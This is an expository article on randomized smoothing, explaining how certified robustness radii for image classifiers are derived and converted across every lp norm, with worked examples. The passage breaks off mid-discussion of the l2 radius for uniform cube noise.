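# Certifying robustness against every lp norm with randomized smoothing

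## What a smoothing certificate guarantees and what covering every norm asks of it

Randomized smoothing makes any classifier provably stable under small changes to its input. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common label. From the share of copies that got that label, one can compute a distance within which no change to the input alters the answer. This distance depends on how one measures a change, and most published guarantees pair one measure with one noise distribution. A smaller group of methods aims to guarantee stability under every lp norm, a standard family of measures, with a single smoothing scheme.

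Classifiers need guarantees because of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier fail. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the field's stock illustration, in which a neural network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after noise invisible to a human viewer is added. Formally, a small perturbation v of an input x is adversarial for a classifier f if f(x + v) differs from f(x). Researchers have proposed many training tricks against such attacks, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which the attacker needs only one undefended route. A certificate avoids that game because it guarantees that no perturbation in a stated set changes the classifier's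 output, however the attacker searches for one.

The stated set is usually a ball in some lp norm. For a perturbation v with d coordinates,

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

The l1 norm sums the absolute changes, the l2 norm is ordinary distance, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change. For p below 1, the formula still works but the triangle inequality fails, so the result is called a quasi-norm. In two dimensions, the l2 ball of radius 1 is a disc. The l1 ball is a square with its corners on the axes, and the l-infinity ball is an upright square with sides of length 2 that contains both. For p below 1, the ball is a four-pointed star with sides that curve inwards.

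These differences are large for images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation of l2 size 1.0 (with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1) can change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by about 25 levels, or 1,000 values by about 8. The l1 sizes of these perturbations are about 1, 10 and 31, and their l-infinity sizes are about 1, 0.1 and 0.03. A guarantee in one norm is therefore a poor guide to protection in another.

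Now the smoothed classifier. Call the given model f the base classifier, and let ε be random noise. The smoothed classifier g returns

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big),$$

and the probability of the winning label is the top-class probability, p_A. A certified radius in the lp norm is a number R such that g(x + v) = g(x) for every v with ‖v‖_p < R. Nothing in this definition requires g(x) to be right. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns one and the same label with probability 0.75 on every input: it earns a certificate everywhere and has no use. They also point out that an input which an attacker has already manipulated can carry a certificate of its own. This is why experimenters report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and with a radius at least as large as a stated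 value.

### The standard procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling, usually with the procedure Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY. CERTIFY first draws 100 noisy copies of x and takes their most common label as its guess at the most probable one. It then draws a fresh batch of n = 100,000 copies and counts how many, k, get the guessed label. From k and n it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, which exceeds the true probability with chance at most α = 0.001. If the bound is 1/2 or less, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the label and the radius that corresponds to the bound. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and the l2 norm, that radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) with the bound substituted for p_A, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

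The procedure uses a fresh batch because the confidence bound is valid only for a label fixed before counting. The winning label's count in the batch that selected it tends to overestimate its true probability. A wrong first guess does little harm because the true probability of a losing label is at most 1/2, so the procedure will almost always abstain.

The confidence bound is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. As Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines it, one looks for the smallest p that remains compatible with the count, which comes to solving

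$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p) \ge k\big) = \alpha$$

for p. Suppose all n copies agree. Then the left side is pⁿ and the bound is α^(1/n). With n = 100 and α = 0.001 this gives about 0.933, and with n = 100,000 about 0.99993. For Gaussian noise the corresponding l2 radii are roughly 1.5σ and 3.8σ. A thousand times the work has multiplied the radius by about two and a half, and this is the most favourable case there is, since a base classifier that returns the same label everywhere has an infinite true radius. The ceiling also explains a feature of nearly every plot in this literature: certified accuracy declines gently as the radius grows and then falls to zero at once.

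Part of that ceiling is avoidable. A count out of n has only n + 1 possible values, so there are only n + 1 possible bounds, and Voráček shows that these are more conservative than necessary. When the true p_A is above α^(1/n), the bound never exceeds it, although the procedure is allowed to exceed it in one run in a thousand. He gives a version that adds some randomness to make the error rate equal the allowed rate, and so certifies somewhat larger radii.

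The 0.001 is a probability over the random draws of noise for one input, and it gives no assurance after the fact about any individual certificate. Someone who certifies 10,000 images could get as many as ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore speak of "approximate" certified accuracy, and they derive a correction that is negligible when α is small. The last step of the procedure converts the bound on p_A to a radius. In the Gaussian case, a theorem guarantees that the radius is correct whenever the bound is, so this step adds no further probability of error.

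Certifying images in this way takes a lot of computing time. *RRISE* (2026) puts it at more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. The base classifier also has to recognise noisy images well, or p_A will be too low to certify anything. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply when the base classifier was trained only on clean images. Researchers therefore usually train it on images with the same noise they later use for certification.

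### The worst base classifier

The conversion to a radius uses only the noise distribution and p_A. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property, and it makes smoothing applicable to any network. The drawback is that the certificate must hold for all of the many base classifiers that share the same p_A at x, including those that do badly when the input is perturbed.

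So fix a shift v and ask which base classifier, among all those with the observed p_A, loses the most votes for the winning label when the noise moves from x to x + v. Write q for the density of the noise, and h(z) for the probability that the base classifier returns the winning label at the point x + z. The share of votes that survives in the worst case is

$$W(p_A, v) = \min_{0 \le h \le 1} \int h(z)\, q(z - v)\, dz \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int h(z)\, q(z)\, dz = p_A.$$

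This is the Neyman-Pearson bound. If W(p_A, v) is above 1/2, the label keeps its majority at x + v no matter what the base classifier is.

The threshold of 1/2 groups all the other labels into one class. Many papers state their theorems with a separate upper bound for the runner-up, but Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, observe that implementations usually set this bound to 1 − p_A, which is equivalent. Grouping the labels loses little in practice, since Cohen and colleagues found that votes for labels other than the winner mostly go to a single label.

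A minimum over all possible classifiers looks hopeless to compute. It is in fact easy to describe, and a small invented example shows why. Divide the input space into four regions and suppose that the noise falls into them with these probabilities:

| Region | Noise around x | Noise around x + v | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
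| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The likelihood ratio at a point is the density of the shifted noise there divided by the density of the unshifted noise. It is the number of votes the point supplies after the shift for each vote it supplies now. The worst classifier with p_A = 0.8 assigns the winning label to the points with the lowest ratios, adding points in increasing order of ratio until their votes total 0.8. These points make up regions 1 and 2 and half of region 3. After the shift they supply 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.45 of the votes, which is less than half, so the label may lose. With p_A = 0.9, the worst classifier also includes the rest of region 3. The total after the shift is then 0.6, which is more than half, so the prediction is safe against this v.

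The general argument is the same. Let S be the set of points with likelihood ratio at most t, with t chosen so that the unshifted noise falls in S with probability p_A. (If many points tie at exactly t, one takes a fraction of them, as with region 3.) Any rival classifier with the same p_A must give up some of S and take an equal amount of unshifted probability outside it. Each unit of probability it gives up becomes at most t units after the shift, and each unit it takes on becomes more than t, so the rival can't end up with fewer surviving votes than S. Cohen and colleagues prove this in half a page. It is essentially the lemma that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 to design the most powerful statistical test between two hypotheses.

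A radius computed from the exact value of W, with the shortest dangerous shift correctly identified, is tight, meaning that no one can enlarge it without more information about the base classifier than p_A. The smoothed classifier may still be stable far beyond this radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the base classifier is wrong in a band around x and right everywhere else. With a suitable band width, the right label wins the vote at every point on the line, so the true radius is infinite. But at x it wins only narrowly, so the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

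### The certified region and the balls inside it

Collect all the shifts that pass the test, for the given noise and p_A:

$$C = \{\, v : W(p_A, v) > 1/2 \,\}.$$

This is the certified region. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, describe it as an intersection: each smoothed classifier that agrees with what one has observed at x has its own set of harmless perturbations, and C contains the perturbations that are harmless for all of them. (Like the threshold of 1/2, their working version asks that the winning label keep an outright majority.) No lp norm appears in the definition. The norm comes in only when one wants to summarise C by a single number, and the number is then the radius of the largest lp ball that fits inside:

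$$R_p = \inf\{\, \|v\|_p : v \notin C \,\}.$$

The two descriptions agree because a ball around zero lies inside C exactly when no shift outside C is short enough to fall in the ball. Hong, Wang and Hong (2022), in *UniCR*, illustrate this in two dimensions. They call the edge of C the "robustness boundary" and enlarge a diamond (the l1 ball), a disc (l2) and an upright square (l-infinity) inside it until each one touches, generally at different points. Each ball touches the boundary in the worst direction for its norm. If C is a disc, as it is for Gaussian noise, the diamond touches it at the tips on the axes and the square touches it at the corners on the diagonals. The l2 ball then fills C, but the diamond and the square leave part of it uncovered, so a perturbation can be longer than the certified l1 or l-infinity radius and still be provably harmless. The same is true of any ball whose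 shape differs from that of C. Hong and colleagues say that predictions inside the boundary are certified to be "consistent and correct", but they are guaranteed to be correct only if the prediction at x is correct.

Covering every norm with one smoothing scheme thus comes down to checking, for each p and each candidate radius r, that

$$\min_{\|v\|_p \le r} W(p_A, v) > 1/2.$$

In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write the left side as a double minimum, over base classifiers and over shifts. This involves finding the worst classifier for a given shift, which means computing W, and finding the worst direction, which is the shift of a given size in the chosen norm that gives the lowest W.

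A method that replaces W with a smaller value, because the exact one is too hard to compute, certifies a smaller radius than it might have, but the certificate is still valid. If a method overlooks the worst direction, however, its radius is too large and the certificate is false. Yang and colleagues show with an inequality that evaluating the bound along any one direction gives only an upper limit on the certified radius, which equals the radius only if that direction is the worst. A method therefore needs a proof that its chosen direction is the worst, usually based on the symmetry of the noise and of the norm.

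The available methods differ mainly in how they carry out the two tasks. For Gaussian noise, both can be solved analytically. For some other noises with enough symmetry, the worst direction is known in advance, and W reduces to an integral over level sets, the surfaces on which the noise density is constant. The differential method of Yang and colleagues bounds how fast votes can be lost under an infinitesimal shift in any direction and adds up the losses, instead of computing W for a finite shift. Zhang and colleagues use a dual problem that replaces the search over classifiers with a search over a single number. Hong and colleagues estimate the relevant probabilities by sampling and search for the worst direction numerically. They scale a trial perturbation until it reaches the boundary of C, then rotate it to see whether a shorter one also reaches the boundary.

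## Converting one Gaussian certificate into a radius for every norm

The way to cover every norm with the least computation is to run the standard procedure once with Gaussian noise and convert the l2 radius it returns into a radius for each other norm. The conversion needs no further samples, and the resulting radii are the baseline that any more elaborate method must improve on.

### Why Gaussian noise certifies an l2 ball

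Let each coordinate of the noise be an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For a shift v, the likelihood ratio at the noise value z is

$$\frac{q(z-v)}{q(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{2\,v\cdot z - \|v\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The likelihood ratio depends on z only through v·z and increases with it, so ranking points by the ratio is the same as ranking them by how far they lie in the direction of v. The worst base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to v and gives the winning label to every point on the side where v·z is smaller.

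Under the unshifted noise, v·z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖v‖₂. For the votes to total p_A, the boundary must sit at v·z = σ‖v‖₂Φ⁻¹(p_A). The shift raises the mean of v·z to ‖v‖₂² and leaves its spread alone, so the surviving share of votes is

$$W(p_A, v) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖v‖₂ is less than r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The condition doesn't depend on the direction of v, so the certified region is exactly an l2 ball of radius r. Cohen and colleagues were the first to prove this. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier derived a smaller radius for the same noise from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had derived a somewhat better one from information theory.

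### The conversion formula

The radii for all the other norms follow from r:

$$R_p = \begin{cases} r & \text{for } 0 < p \le 2,\\ r\, d^{\,1/p - 1/2} & \text{for } p > 2,\end{cases} \qquad R_\infty = \frac{r}{\sqrt d}.$$

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, state the case of p at or above 2 and call it straightforward. Each case takes a line to prove:

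- For p up to 2, scale v so that ‖v‖_p = 1. No coordinate then exceeds 1 in size, so v_i² ≤ |v_i|^p, and summing gives ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖_p.
- For p above 2, the power-mean inequality gives ‖v‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) ‖v‖_p.

In both cases a perturbation with lp size below R_p has l2 size below r. Neither line uses the triangle inequality for the lp norm, so the formula holds for p below 1 as well.

Converting the l2 radius r with norm inequalities loses nothing here. The inequalities are exact only for special vectors, but those vectors point in the worst directions. A perturbation of a single coordinate has the same size in every norm, so for p up to 2, changing one coordinate by slightly more than r gives a perturbation outside the l2 ball whose lp size is just above r. For p above 2, changing every coordinate by slightly more than r/√d gives a perturbation whose l2 size is just above r and whose lp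 size is just above R_p. The worst base classifier depends only on a single colour value in the first case and only on the total brightness of the image in the second. A certificate based only on p_A has to cover these classifiers, even though nobody would build them.

A linear base classifier shows how much larger the certified radius could be if we knew more about the classifier. Suppose it has weights w and its score at x is m above the threshold. Its true lp radius is m/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged and that r equals its true l2 radius, m/‖w‖₂. The converted l-infinity radius is then m/(√d‖w‖₂), while the true l-infinity radius is m/‖w‖₁. These are equal only if all the weights have the same absolute value. If the classifier uses a single coordinate, the true radius is √d times larger than the converted one.

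The formula is tight for Gaussian noise, but another noise distribution might do better. Mohapatra and colleagues note that uniform noise gives larger l1 radii but does poorly in l2. For p above 2, Kumar and colleagues prove that if the noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from the same distribution, no choice of distribution improves on the Gaussian's dependence on d.

### A worked example

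If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and r = 1.163. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| every p up to 2 | 1.163 | 1.163 |
| l4 | 0.156 | 0.059 |
| l-infinity | 0.021 (5.4/255) | 0.0030 (0.76/255) |

Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. The l-infinity radius of 0.76/255 in the last entry is therefore too small to cover any altered file. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, the radius would be only about 1.25/255. However, the comparison holds σ fixed, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so a larger σ can recover some of the loss.

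The same ImageNet certificate guarantees that changing any one colour value to any other value will not change the prediction, since the l2 size of that change is at most 1. The l-infinity radius is tiny because it has to cover perturbations that change all 150,528 values at once. To check a particular perturbation, it therefore makes more sense to compare its l2 size with r than to use the converted radii.

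All these radii are computed from the same confidence bound for p_A, and they are all valid unless that bound fails, which would put all of them in doubt. The error rate of 0.001 therefore does not need to be divided among the norms.

### Combining an l1 and an l-infinity guarantee

Conversion starts from a radius in one norm, whereas Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, start from radii in two. They ask what an l1 radius ε₁ and an l-infinity radius ε∞ together imply for the norms in between, assuming ε∞ < ε₁ < dε∞ so that neither ball contains the other.

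The prediction is then constant on the union of the two balls. The l1 ball sticks out of the cube along the axes, and the corners of the cube stick out of the l1 ball. Between them the union has dents, and these limit the lp ball that fits inside. Its exact radius is

$$\left(\varepsilon_\infty^p + \frac{(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\right)^{1/p},$$

which shrinks as d grows. The convex hull of the union, the smallest convex set that contains both balls, fills in the dents. The largest lp ball inside the hull has radius

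$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty} - \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty} \right\rfloor, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

and d no longer appears.

Croce and Hein prove this by examining the faces of the hull, but the linear classifier above gives a shorter proof. A closed convex set is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, so we can look for the nearest flat boundary consistent with both guarantees. If its weights are scaled so that m = ε₁, the l1 guarantee means that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the l-infinity guarantee means that their absolute values sum to at most ε₁/ε∞. The lp distance ε₁/‖w‖_q is smallest when the weights are as concentrated as these limits allow, with as many weights of 1 as fit into the sum and one weight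 of α for the remainder. Substituting these weights into the distance gives the formula.

When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the l2 radius is √(ε₁ε∞). For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, so the hull gives an l2 radius of 0.125, compared with 0.037 for the union.

Using the hull requires showing that the prediction can't change in the parts of it outside both balls. This can be shown for ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network divides the input space into polytopes and is affine (linear plus a constant) on each, so the decision boundaries inside a polytope are flat. If both balls stay inside the polytope around x, any half-space that contains both balls also contains their hull. Croce and Hein add a training penalty that pushes the polytope walls and the decision boundaries away from the training points in both norms. On CIFAR-10,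 existing verification tools could then certify about 35% of 1,000 test images against all three of l1 changes of 2, l2 changes of 0.1 and l-infinity changes of 2/255. None of the ten other training schemes they tried got above 2%. The test error was 47%, compared with 23% for plain training.

A smoothed classifier has no such polytopes. Croce and Hein leave open whether their ideas extend to other kinds of certificate. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses the theorem only to motivate training against attacks in the two extreme norms, which yields no guarantee. For smoothing, the argument would work if the certified region C were convex, since a convex region that contains both balls also contains their convex hull. Both radii would also have to belong to the same smoothed classifier. An l1 radius obtained with Laplace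 noise and an l-infinity radius obtained with Gaussian noise describe two different classifiers, so the convex-hull argument cannot combine them.

For Gaussian noise, C is a ball, which is convex. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that C stays convex when the certificate also uses the gradient of the winning label's vote, which makes C larger and no longer a ball. Their proof relies on the worst base classifier giving the winning label to a convex set of points. With Laplace noise in two or more dimensions, this set need not be convex, so the proof does not carry over directly, though C might still be convex.

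Suppose the noise is uniform on a cube with sides of length 2b. If a shift v has no coordinate larger than 2b in absolute value, the old and new cubes share a fraction O(v) = ∏(1 − |v_i|/2b) of their volume. In the worst case, the classifier assigns the winning label to all of the old cube outside the new one. The label then loses 1 − O(v) of the votes, so v is safe when O(v) > 3/2 − p_A. The logarithm of O is a sum of concave functions, so the set of safe shifts is convex and the hull theorem applies.

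The hull formula may still be a poor way to get a radius. In the CIFAR-10 example above, it gives an l2 radius of 0.157 from the Gaussian l1 and l-infinity radii, while the true l2 radius is 1.163. The hull is useful to someone who knows only two radii and that C is convex.

### Norms with p below 1

The Gaussian radius r holds for every p below 1, but images allow a larger radius when r exceeds 1. If colour values run from 0 to 1, no coordinate can change by more than 1, which rules out the one-coordinate perturbation that made the conversion tight. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses this to convert an l1 radius R into an lp radius of R^(1/p) when R is above 1. Similarly, for Gaussian noise, if |v_i| ≤ 1 for every i, then ‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖v‖_p^p for all p up to 2, so the lp radius is at least r^(2/p). In the example, that gives 1.35 for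 l1 and 1.83 for p = 1/2.

Levine and Feizi also build a smoothing scheme specifically for p below 1. It cuts the range of each colour value into bins at random places and shows the base classifier only the ends of the bin that each value falls in. With bins of fixed width Λ, a cut separates two values that differ by δ with probability δ/Λ (or 1, if δ is larger than Λ). Drawing the width at random as well makes this probability a concave function of δ, and a suitable distribution of widths makes it exactly δ^p/α for a chosen α ≥ 1. The chance that the base classifier sees any difference between x and x + v is then at most Σ|v_i|^p/α, so the averaged score of each label, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't change by more than that. If the top two scores differ by G, the prediction can't change while Σ|v_i|^p < αG/2. Because stored images have finitely many colour levels, the scheme can compute the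 average exactly from a fixed list of at most 18,000 cut patterns, so the certificate has no probability of error.

The radii look large because the quasi-norm raises the sum to the power 1/p. With α = 18, the largest value in their main results, the sum can reach at most 9, equivalent to nine complete changes of a colour value. That gives a radius of 81 for p = 1/2 and 729 for p = 1/3. On CIFAR-10 they certify 42% of images at an l1/2 radius of 40, compared with 29% for converted certificates from their earlier l1 method. One of their ImageNet models certifies many images at a radius close to 80 and keeps more than 50% accuracy on clean images.

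They compare the scheme only with converted l1 certificates, though Gaussian smoothing would have been another natural baseline. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 3, with a clean accuracy of 44%. For bounded inputs, that radius converts to an l1/2 radius of 81. The bins also can't cover every norm, because the construction needs δ^p to be concave, which limits it to p ≤ 1.

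## The level-set method for exact radii

For Gaussian noise, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary, so the Neyman-Pearson bound W is easy to compute. For most other noise distributions, the boundary is curved, and W is an integral over a region in thousands of dimensions. The level-set method of Yang and colleagues divides that region into slices of equal noise density. If the density depends only on the distance from the centre, only a one-variable integral remains and the radius is exact.

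### Slicing the noise by density

For a density level t, the superlevel set contains every point where the noise density is at least t:

$$U_t = \{\, z : q(z) \ge t \,\}.$$

The edge of U_t, written ∂U_t, is the level set for t. In two dimensions, if the density is pictured as the height of a hill, U_t is the ground above altitude t and ∂U_t is the contour line at that altitude.

In the worst case, the base classifier gives the losing labels the points with the highest likelihood ratio. Write the cut-off ratio as 1/κ. The points at or above it form the Neyman-Pearson set,

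$$N_\kappa = \{\, z : q(z-v) \ge q(z)/\kappa \,\}.$$

Now take only the points of this set where the density is exactly t. Each of them lies on ∂U_t. Its shifted density q(z − v) must be at least t/κ, so it also lies inside the superlevel set U_{t/κ} after that set has moved by v. Collecting the points for all levels gives

$$N_\kappa = \bigcup_{t>0} \big(\partial U_t \cap (U_{t/\kappa} + v)\big).$$

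On the map of the hill, this amounts to tracing the contours onto a second sheet and sliding that sheet by v. For each original contour at altitude t, we keep the part inside the traced contour for altitude t/κ.

Call the stretch that one keeps A_t, and let B_t be the part of ∂U_t that lies outside U_{tκ} − v. Let p₀ be the probability of N_κ under the unshifted noise and p₁ its probability under the shifted noise. With dS for a small patch of surface,

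$$p_0 = \int_0^\infty t \left(\int_{A_t} \frac{dS}{\|\nabla q\|_2}\right) dt, \qquad
p_1 = \int_0^\infty t \left(\int_{B_t} \frac{dS}{\|\nabla q\|_2}\right) dt.$$

The inner integrals are over surfaces. The level sets for t and t + dt are dt/‖∇q‖₂ apart, so each patch of surface represents a thin layer of that thickness, whose probability is its volume times the density t. The second integral is over the same set, in coordinates centred on the shifted noise. In these coordinates the original noise is displaced by −v, and a point where the shifted noise has density t belongs to the set if the original density there is at most κt.

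Each choice of v and κ gives one exact value of the bound, W(p_A, v) = 1 − p₁ at p_A = 1 − p₀. The integrals hold for any noise with a differentiable density, but they are hard to evaluate because the surface of integration is the part of one level set inside a shifted superlevel set.

### Round noise

For round noise, the level sets are spheres and the superlevel sets are balls. Let the density be ψ(‖z‖₂) with ψ decreasing, and let D be the l2 size of the shift. One then needs only the share of a sphere of radius r that lies outside a ball of radius s whose centre is D away. This share is

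$$F(r,s,D) = B\!\left(\frac{(r+D)^2 - s^2}{4Dr}\right),$$

where B is the distribution function of the beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2, which numerical libraries supply. The formula holds because the sphere and the ball's surface meet in a plane perpendicular to the shift. How far a random point of a sphere lies along a fixed axis follows this beta distribution, once one rescales the range to run from 0 to 1.

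The two probabilities are now averages over a single random number, the distance r of the noise from its centre, whose density is proportional to r^(d−1)ψ(r):

$$p_0 = \mathbb{E}_r\big[1 - F(r, s_0, D)\big], \qquad p_1 = \mathbb{E}_r\big[F(r, s_1, D)\big],$$

with ψ(s₀) = ψ(r)/κ and ψ(s₁) = κψ(r). If the required density is above the peak of ψ, the ball is empty and F equals 1.

The flat boundary for Gaussian noise is a special case. There s₀² = r² + 2σ² log κ, and the boundary cuts every sphere at a distance D/2 − (σ²/D) log κ from the centre. This distance doesn't depend on r, so the cuts all lie in one plane. For noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), the relation is s₀ = r + λ log κ. Distances from the two noise centres then differ by a fixed amount at every point on the boundary, so the boundary is a hyperboloid, and the worst base classifier's decision boundary curves around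 one of the centres.

### Building the table

Computing a radius directly from a user's p_A requires a nested search, because for every candidate radius one must find the κ that matches p_A and then check whether p₁ has reached 1/2. Yang and colleagues avoid the nesting by fixing the shift, finding the κ for which p₁ = 1/2, and recording p₀. Because p₁ rises with κ, a binary search finds this κ. The recorded p₀ is the smallest share of the votes at x that could grow to one half under this shift.

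In three dimensions the beta distribution is uniform, so one can do the sums by hand. Take noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂) and a shift of length 2. A cut-off ratio of 1 gives the losing labels everything on the far side of the midpoint, and p₁ is 0.724, which is too much. A ratio of 2.72 gives 0.431, which is too little. Trying 1.65, 2.12 and 2.40 gives 0.594, 0.517 and 0.475, and the search settles at 2.23. At that ratio p₀ is 0.126. Repeating the search for other lengths produces this table:

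| Length of shift | Cut-off ratio (1/κ) | Stored p₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 4.70 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 0.021 |

The certified radius for an input is the largest length in the table whose stored p₀ is at least 1 − p_A. If p_A = 0.9, then 1 − p_A = 0.1, which lies between the second and third entries, so the certified radius is 2. The exact radius is about 2.27. Because the lookup always rounds down, a coarse table gives a smaller radius but never a false certificate. A finer table closes most of the gap.

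The table depends on the noise and on d but not on the image or the network, so it can be computed once and reused for every input. The averages over r are computed by numerical integration, without sampling, so they add nothing to the 0.001 chance of error in the confidence bound for p_A. An implementer still has to make sure that numerical error can't push a stored p₀ above its true value.

### What symmetry settles and what it leaves open

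The published algorithm shifts the noise only along the first coordinate axis. For round noise this is enough for every norm, because W depends only on the l2 size of the shift. The certified region is therefore an l2 ball, as it is for Gaussian noise, and the conversion formula from the Gaussian case applies with the table's radius in place of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). One table thus gives a tight radius for every lp norm. The ratios between those radii are the same as for Gaussian noise, so changing the profile ψ scales the l-infinity and l2 radii by the same factor.

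Getting different ratios takes noise of another shape, and then someone has to solve two problems for that shape.

How easily the integrals can be computed depends partly on the shape of the overlap. Two cubes with parallel sides overlap in a box, whose volume is the product of its side lengths. Two shifted l1 balls generally overlap in an irregular polytope, which has no comparably simple volume formula. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe the integrals as efficient to compute in highly symmetric cases, when the superlevel sets are concentric balls or cubes.

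The other is the worst direction. A single direction gives only an upper limit on the radius unless someone proves it is the worst. The symmetries of a cube, which swap coordinates and flip signs, make all the axes equivalent to one another, and likewise all the long diagonals. But they don't determine whether a shift along an axis does more damage than a shift along a diagonal, or whether something in between does more than either.

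Yang and colleagues derive radii for the following combinations of noise and norm. Densities are up to a constant factor.

| Noise | Norms | How the radius is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | l1, l2, l-infinity | formula |
| uniform on a ball | l1, l2, l-infinity | overlap of two balls |
| exp(−‖z‖₂/λ) | l1, l2, l-infinity | differential method; level-set table as an exact check |
| ‖z/λ‖₂^(−j) exp(−‖z/λ‖₂^k) | l2 | level-set table |
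| (1 + ‖z/λ‖₂^k)^(−a) | l2 | level-set table |
| uniform on a cube | l1, l-infinity | overlap of two cubes |
| exponential or power law in ‖z‖∞ | l1, l-infinity | differential method |
| exponential in ‖z‖₁, including Laplace | l1, l-infinity | differential method |
| independent coordinates of several other kinds, including Pareto | l1 | differential method |

Level-set tables appear only for round noise. The radii for smoothly varying noise with cubic level sets come from the differential method, although the overlap is tractable there too. Two round families are listed with l2 radii only, and the conversion formula gives their radii for the other norms.

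### Uniform noise on a cube, one norm at a time

Uniform noise illustrates the problem of the worst direction without integrals. Its density is constant inside the cube, so the only superlevel set that matters is the cube itself. If the cube has sides of length 2b, a shift v moves coordinate i by a fraction a_i = |v_i|/(2b) of a side. The shift is safe when the overlap of the old and new cubes, O(v) = ∏(1 − a_i), is above 3/2 − p_A.

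This example uses the same values as the Gaussian example for CIFAR-10: σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and d = 3,072. A uniform variable on [−b, b] has standard deviation b/√3, so b = 0.866 and each cube has side 2b = 1.732. The cubes must share more than 0.51 of their volume. The certified radius in each norm is the length of the shortest shift that reduces the overlap to 0.51.

**The l1 norm.** A product of factors 1 − a_i is never smaller than 1 minus the sum of the a_i, and the two are equal when only one a_i is nonzero. Moving one coordinate is therefore the worst way to spend a given l1 size, and

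$$R_1 = 2b\,(p_A - \tfrac12) = 1.732 \times 0.49 = 0.849.$$

**The l-infinity norm.** Every factor shrinks as its own coordinate moves further, so the worst shift of l-infinity size r moves all the coordinates by r. This is a shift along a long diagonal. The overlap is (1 − r/2b)^d, which gives

$$R_\infty = 2b\left(1 - \big(\tfrac32 - p_A\big)^{1/d}\right) = 1.732 \times 0.000219 = 0.00038.$$

This is about a tenth of 1/255, so the radius is far too small to cover any altered image file.

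Both formulas appear in Yang and colleagues, who credit them to Lee and colleagues (2019). They also give 2b(p_A − 1/2)/d as an approximation to the l-infinity radius for large d. In this example it gives 0.00028, which is 27% too small but still a valid radius to certify. The approximation assumes that the overlap falls linearly with the size of the shift, which is accurate only when p_A is close to 1/2.

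**The l2 norm.** Their list has no l2 radius for the cube, and neither argument above gives one. The l1 argument relied on the sum of the a_i, and the l-infinity argument relied on the freedom to move every coordinate at once. With a fixed l2 size, however, we can move one coordinate far or many a little, but not both.

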